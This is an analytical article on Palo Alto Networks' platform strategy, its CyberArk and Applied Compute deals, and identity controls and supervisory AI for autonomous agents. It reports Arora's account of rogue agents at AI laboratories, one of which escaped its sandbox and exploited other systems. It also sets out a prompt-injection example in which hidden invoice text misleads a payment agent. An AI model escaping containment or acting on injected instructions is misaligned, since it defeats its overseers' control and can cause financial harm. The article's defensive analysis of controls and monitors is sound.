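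On 19 July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, showing the danger of depending on one supplier. On Palo Alto Networks' call a month later, Arora said his company first sends such updates to a sample of 1% to 3% of machines, then releases them in phases, and lets customers control the process. A JPMorgan analyst asked whether the outage was changing how technology chiefs thought about their exposure to a single vendor. Arora replied that customers were now looking at alternatives to CrowdStrike, including his own products, but he did not say why a company should be comfortable depending on one supplier for even more of its security.

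The outage doesn't clearly count against platforms, because a best-of-breed buyer who had chosen CrowdStrike for every laptop would have suffered just as much. Releasing updates in stages also makes a mass failure less likely. But if one happens, a customer that buys its firewalls, remote access and monitoring from the same company has more to lose.

The same goes for flaws in the security products themselves. In April 2024 Palo Alto Networks disclosed a firewall flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, which attackers were already using to take full control of devices without a password. That November, attackers combined two more flaws to break in through the firewalls' management page, and the monitoring group Shadowserver counted about 2,000 compromised devices.

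Other firewall makers have had similar flaws, and a company with 83 products has more products to patch. But a customer that buys its monitoring from a different supplier has an independent chance of noticing that an attacker is using its firewall against it. Virtual patching is little help when the flaw is in the firewall itself.

### Growth since 2024

Customers have accepted the offer. Palo Alto Networks added about 65 platformizations in the quarter to April 2024 and about 220 in the quarter to July 2026. One customer can apparently count more than once, because the company also reports customers with "multiple platformizations". It aims to reach more than 4,000 platformizations by fiscal 2030. It has also raised its target for NGS ARR, the yearly value of its newer subscriptions, from $15 billion to $20 billion.

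The growth of NGS ARR looks spectacular in 2026, but most of the jump came from buying CyberArk and Chronosphere.

| Quarter to | NGS ARR | Growth in a year | Growth without the two acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $4.22 billion | 43% | 43% |
| April 2025 | $5.09 billion | 34% | 34% |
| January 2026 | $6.33 billion | 33% | 28% |
| April 2026 | $8.13 billion | 60% | 28% |
| July 2026 | $9.10 billion | 63% | Not given |
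| October 2026 | $9.73 billion | 66% | Not given |

The organic figure for January comes from MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the October results come from secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). Golechha said in June that the company would stop separating the acquisitions in its forecasts. Growth in the new forecast is a rough substitute for the organic figure, because both acquisitions are included in both years' totals. secwatch.observer gives the forecast as about $11.5 billion of NGS ARR by July 2027, which would be 26% more than a year earlier.

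Arora attributed the November results to an unprecedented threat environment, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026). But some of the recent growth came from a customer buying a way to monitor its own computers, which has little to do with fear of hackers. Chronosphere's recurring revenue rose from just over $300 million to more than $500 million in the quarter to July 2026, and that increase was about a fifth of the NGS ARR Palo Alto Networks added. At least $100 million of the increase came from one AI developer that was moving its monitoring from another supplier, and Golechha expected the move to continue into the next quarter.

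The strategy brought larger commitments from customers, but revenue has not accelerated as much as Arora suggested it would. Revenue was growing at 19% a year when he announced the strategy. Growth slowed to 12% by the quarter to July 2024 and had recovered only to 15% by the quarter to January 2026, two years after the announcement. It may have picked up since Mythos, as Arora says. He and Golechha both reported faster growth in new orders.

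### AI laboratories as competitors

In early 2026, investors worried that AI laboratories would take over security companies' business. If a model can find and repair flaws, a customer might not need a platform. In February, Arora told analysts he was "still confused" about why the market saw AI as a threat to cybersecurity, Channel Dive reported. He argued that AI agents and the computers they run on give attackers more targets, so customers would need more protection.

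By June he was arguing more specifically that models raise too many false alarms to act alone, lack the live data that a security platform has, and don't sit in the path of traffic as a platform does. In September he joked that security companies had been "convicted of near death" nine months earlier because AI was going to eat their lunch, and that now "we're all going to be enjoying this feast together". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had become partners. He also said customers were tired of hearing about new flaws and wanted to know what to do about them.

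Events have supported him so far. Excluding acquisitions, NGS ARR kept growing at 28% through April 2026, and his company now sells a service that uses the laboratories' models to test customers' defences. But Palo Alto Networks relies on the laboratories for those models, and one of them is also a customer worth more than $200 million a year. If they start selling repairs as well as models, it will be competing with companies it depends on. It has agreed to buy Applied Compute, which adapts models with freely available weights, and this could reduce that dependence.

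### The $1 trillion of old security

In September 2026 Arora said there was "approximately $1 trillion of global cybersecurity debt" that companies had to modernise. By debt he meant unrepaired weaknesses and old products that can't cope with automated attacks. He gave no source or calculation for the number, and nobody on the call asked for one. A Morgan Stanley analyst repeated it when she asked how he could help customers replace old products faster.

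Golechha put the company's total potential market at $340 billion by 2030 on the same call. That figure is for future sales, while Arora's $1 trillion is for a backlog, so it doesn't confirm or refute his number. It is unclear which products Arora counts as outdated, or whether he means their original price or the cost of replacing them, so the $1 trillion is best treated as a sales claim.

Arora's account suggests that customers will be slow to clear the backlog. He said they were busy with other AI projects, waited for old contracts to end, and typically took one to three years to change over. He also said open-source models could already compete with Mythos. If he is right on both points, most customers will face the new attacks with much of their old equipment still in place, and they can't wait for a platform to fix that equipment's known weaknesses.

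## AI agents as identities that need controls and supervision

Arora's third claim is that companies should treat an AI agent like a system administrator, with its own identity, narrow permissions and close supervision. He gave this as a main reason for buying CyberArk, the largest purchase in his company's history. By November 2026 he had added that permissions alone would not keep agents safe.

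### How identity security works

When someone logs in, an identity system first checks who they are, using a password, a fingerprint or a code sent to their phone. Software proves its identity with a certificate, a secret key or a token, which is a string of characters that other systems accept in place of a password. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one. The system then decides what the person or program may do. For example, a payroll clerk can open the salary file but can't change the firewall.

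Some permissions, such as the right to delete a database or create new accounts, are dangerous enough to need more care. Companies protect them with privileged access management (PAM) software, which CyberArk became known for. The software keeps the administrator's password in a vault, opens a session for one task, records what happens and then changes the password. It can limit the session to one database and one hour. Ordinary employees get identity and access management (IAM), which mostly handles logging in.

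On the 30 July 2025 call announcing the CyberArk deal, Arora compared identity and access management (IAM) to his office badge. The badge lets him into the building, but "the badge doesn't know what I'm doing once I'm inside the office" (transcript, Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

### Why every agent would be a privileged user

A chatbot that only answers questions needs few permissions. Arora says a useful agent needs "arms and legs". To book a flight, for example, it has to log in to the airline's site and spend money. The agent therefore holds credentials, and Arora told analysts that "every one of these agents is going to be unsupervised". He concluded that each must count as a privileged user.

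That conclusion is too broad if he means it literally, because the danger of an unsupervised agent depends on what its permissions allow. An agent that can only read the canteen menu is harmless. Matt Cohen, then CyberArk's chief executive, was more careful on the same call, saying that every identity needs "the right level" of privileged controls.

Arora also applies the rule to people and ordinary software. In his shareholder letter on the deal, *A Letter from Chairman and CEO Nikesh Arora*, he contrasts this with the "IAM fallacy". He doesn't define the term, but the letter's argument suggests he means the belief that a login check is enough for most users and that only a few administrators need close control. An intruder who steals an ordinary employee's password passes the login check and can then look for something more valuable.

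The main objection to giving everyone PAM has been its cost. Arora wrote in the letter that companies can now deploy PAM at the same cost as IAM. On the call that day, he said he still had to work out a lower price with CyberArk, adding, "If I can unlock that, it doesn't matter what we paid."

His own company's agents raise the same problem. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (November 2025), he predicted that unsecured agents would become an insider threat, a danger from someone who already has legitimate access. A few minutes later he launched AgentiX, a set of agents for security teams that connects to thousands of security and IT tools, and promised "true autonomy". An agent that can isolate computers and change security settings is among the most privileged a company could have, so by his argument it needs the tightest controls.

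### The $25 billion bet on CyberArk

Palo Alto Networks offered $45 in cash and 2.2005 of its shares for each CyberArk share, or about $25 billion. It had made at least 17 acquisitions in the previous seven years, none for more than $800 million, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO* of July 2025. Arora usually bought start-ups because he expected new suppliers to replace old ones. He thought identity was different, since customers are "petrified" of replacing a system when they don't know what is connected to it.

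That is a good reason to expect CyberArk to keep its customers, but it also makes customers harder to win from rivals, who have the same protection. It was easier for Arora to sell more to companies that already used CyberArk. CyberArk had about 8 million privileged users at just over 8,000 customers, or roughly 1,000 each, and many of those customers had tens of thousands of employees. Arora wanted to reach hundreds of millions of users.

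He also said he was buying now, after staying out of identity for seven years, because agents would change the market. On 30 July he expected the shift within two to three years. Less than three weeks later, on Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he shortened that to 12 to 24 months without explaining why.

In February 2026, the month its CyberArk acquisition closed, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Koi, a start-up that secures agents on employees' computers, for an estimated $400 million, according to the Israeli news site CTech. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO* reports that in June Arora called CyberArk's success "existential for me". He was referring to investors' willingness to let him make more large acquisitions.

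CyberArk, now called Idira, had revenue of $1.26 billion in the year to July 2026, up 21% if the months before Palo Alto Networks acquired it are included. More than 200 of Palo Alto Networks' existing customers bought Idira for the first time in the last quarter of that year. Alspach reports that revenue growth reached 23% in the quarter to October.

Growth is steady, and there is little sign yet of the turning point Arora predicted, though his 24 months run until August 2027. In September his finance chief forecast about $1.5 billion for the following year, a 19% increase. Arora says demand for securing agents played a major part in Idira's results, but he hasn't said how much of the revenue comes from it. He has also become more modest about CyberArk's lead. In September 2026 he said it had "pole position" in securing agents, but called this "a whole new field where there is no established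 leader".

### The numbers behind the argument

Arora argued for the purchase by claiming that credential theft drives 88% of ransomware attacks. He gave no source. Later on the same call, he applied the figure to "cyberattacks or ransomware attacks", a much larger group.

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, contains two figures of 88%, but neither supports Arora's claim. Stolen credentials featured in 88% of one class of simple web application attacks, and ransomware featured in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. He may have combined the two figures or used another source. Verizon, which sells security services but doesn't depend on identity products, found that about 22% of breaches began with credential abuse.

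The letter gives a broader figure, "nearly 90% of breaches involving stolen or mismanaged credentials", again with no source or sample. By August it was 90% of "our breaches", which suggests cases that Unit 42 investigated. The figure could be right and also consistent with Verizon's 22%, because an attacker who gets in through a software flaw often steals an administrator's password later, and "mismanaged" could cover any account with more rights than it needs. PAM would help in many of these cases, but the figure doesn't show that nine in ten attacks begin with a stolen password, or that better identity products would have stopped them.

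Arora's letter also says that machines outnumber people 80 to 1 in company systems. The figure probably comes from CyberArk's 2025 *Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of 2,600 security decision-makers that put the ratio at 82 to 1. CyberArk, which sells software for securing machine identities, paid for the survey, and respondents had to estimate a number that few companies track well.

A newer ratio is 109 machine identities per person, 79 of them AI agents. That leaves 30 for all other software, compared with about 80 in 2025. Companies are unlikely to have removed more than half their ordinary keys and certificates so quickly, so the two ratios probably count different things. Neither is a good guide to risk, because one agent that can move money poses more risk than 50 that can only read a calendar.

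### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. The company could give the agent a permanent key that lets it pay any amount to any account. Or it could issue a new credential for each batch of invoices. Each credential would expire after 10 minutes and let the agent pay only approved suppliers at their registered accounts, up to $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day. A person would have to approve any change to the supplier list.

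| What goes wrong | Permanent, broad key | Short-lived, narrow credential |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the credential | The thief can pay any account until someone notices | The thief has 10 minutes and can pay only approved suppliers |
| A hostile invoice tells the agent to pay a new account | The payment goes through | The payment system refuses |
| A dishonest approved supplier bills $4,900 for goods it never sent, and hidden text tells the agent that they arrived | The payment goes through | The payment goes through |

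In the last case, the agent's identity and credential are valid and the payment is within its limits. Four such invoices a day would cost the company $19,600 without reaching the daily limit. Identity controls limit the loss, but they can't detect when a permitted payment is a mistake.

Hidden instructions of this kind are called prompt injection. They work because a language model processes its own instructions and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never fully fix this, and advised them to limit what a manipulated model can do. Narrow permissions set such limits, so the warning supports Arora's controls as a way to reduce damage.

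Researchers have also worked on how to prove whom an agent is acting for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025) propose linking a credential for the person, one for the agent and one that records what the person allowed the agent to do. The bank could then see that the invoice agent was acting for a particular finance manager, within stated limits. That helps to assign responsibility after a bad payment, but it would not stop the false invoice from going through.

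The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing methods work reasonably well when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools, but less well when an agent delegates a task to another company's agent, which may delegate it again. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on authorisation, audit trails and prompt injection in a concept paper on agent identity.

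A defence against hostile documents has to track the information an agent uses as well as the agent's identity. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a system that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can block a payment to an account number that came from an email. In a standard test, the system completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It would still have trouble with the dishonest supplier, because the agent has to take some facts from the invoice to do its job.

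### Salesloft Drift and Binance

In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, to export customer records from Salesforce. They then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Businesses had put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and had given it access to their Salesforce records so that it could save the results. Google's researchers said the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

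Palo Alto Networks was one of the victims. It said the attackers took business contact details, internal sales account information and basic data about customer support cases, and that its products and services were not affected. CyberArk was also a victim. Arora had announced the purchase of CyberArk and explained the danger of credential theft days before the thefts began.

The case supports his argument about machine identities. The tokens let the attackers in without a password or a second login check and gave access to far more than a single chat. Okta, another identity company, said attackers had tried to use a stolen token to reach its Salesforce records but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

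The Salesloft breach is weaker evidence for Arora's argument about AI. The attackers took the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's systems, not by tricking the chat agent, and the same attack could have worked if the agent had been an ordinary program. The breach also shows that a company has to apply the right tools to every outside service it connects, not just own them.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack.

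This is closer to the insider threat Arora predicted. Whether his remedy would have helped depends on how the hackers used the tool. If it had more access than its job required, tighter permissions would have reduced the loss. If they misled it into using access it needed, the problem was the same as with the false invoice. Controls on agents would not have stopped the sham interviews, which targeted people.

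### From permissions to supervision

Arora became more cautious about agents during 2026, though he still wanted companies to use them widely. In a podcast interview that year, he said people should hand over about 80% of control to AI, according to Xu's (许) Chinese summary, *一线厂商：超过一半的企业现在用AI的方法是错的*. But he also said companies can't simply plug a general model into their business. A consumer can ignore a chatbot's mistake, but a business agent needs long training on rare situations, as a driverless taxi does.

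On 1 September, Arora told analysts that an agent by definition "possesses agency" and so needs an identity with precise permissions. He said that rogue agents had compromised systems at several leading AI laboratories over the summer, and that one had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and exploited flaws in other systems. He blamed inadequate restrictions on access and called this a "fundamental identity crisis".

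Tighter permissions might have kept that agent away from the vulnerable systems. But an agent that exploits a software flaw can bypass the permission system, so stopping it also requires secure software and a person or another system monitoring what it does.

Arora has argued that human approval can't scale to 10,000 agents. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and each decision took 30 seconds, a company would need more than 80 people doing nothing but reviewing requests. They would probably start approving requests without reading them. A company could instead have people check only some actions, for example by letting an invoice agent pay small, routine bills and send only unusual ones to a person.

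In November, Arora proposed supervisory AI, a model trained to monitor another AI system. Alspach reports that he reached this conclusion because the rogue agents had shown how hard it is to foresee everything an agent might do. Arora said he couldn't supervise an application that another company had trained because he wouldn't know what behaviour was normal for it, so the team that trains an application should also train its supervisor.

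To get into the training business, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. The start-up, founded in 2025 by three former OpenAI researchers, helps companies adapt open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and change. Investors had valued it at $3.25 billion earlier that month, according to *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026). The price was 45 times its annualised revenue of $100 million. Arora said his company had compared nine providers and chosen the best.

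Arora's reasoning is partly sound. A general monitor can detect an agent sending files to an unknown address. But it can't easily detect that a $4,900 payment is wrong without information about how the company checks deliveries, which the people who trained the agent are likely to have.

But if only the people who trained a model can supervise it, this limits Prisma AIRS, the product Arora already sells for protecting customers' AI. Prisma AIRS had more than 1,000 customers by November. Many companies use agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which Palo Alto Networks didn't train. Arora probably meant that outsiders can catch some misbehaviour but not all of it. Even then, his new method would cover only part of the market.

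A supervisor model trained by the same team as the agent may also share its blind spots. If the trainers never considered a dishonest supplier, both models' training may omit that case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Companies have a similar reason for not letting the person who pays the bills audit the accounts.

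The training team could reduce this risk by building the supervisor on a different model and paying outsiders to attack both. It could also have the supervisor check the payment against separate delivery records without reading the invoice, so that hidden text can't manipulate it too. Arora hasn't said in his published remarks whether he plans any of this.

Even a good supervisor would leave work for people. If 10,000 agents each took 100 actions a day and the supervisor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing those would be far better than approving all million actions, but the company would also need to know how many harmful actions the supervisor missed.

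Palo Alto Networks expects to complete the purchase by the end of April 2027, if regulators approve, and forecasts more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue from Applied Compute by fiscal 2029. Much of that revenue could come from training and running models, whether or not the supervision works. Arora told The Wall Street Journal that the deal meant "venturing outside of cybersecurity", and he told analysts that the new business could become bigger than the company's cybersecurity business.
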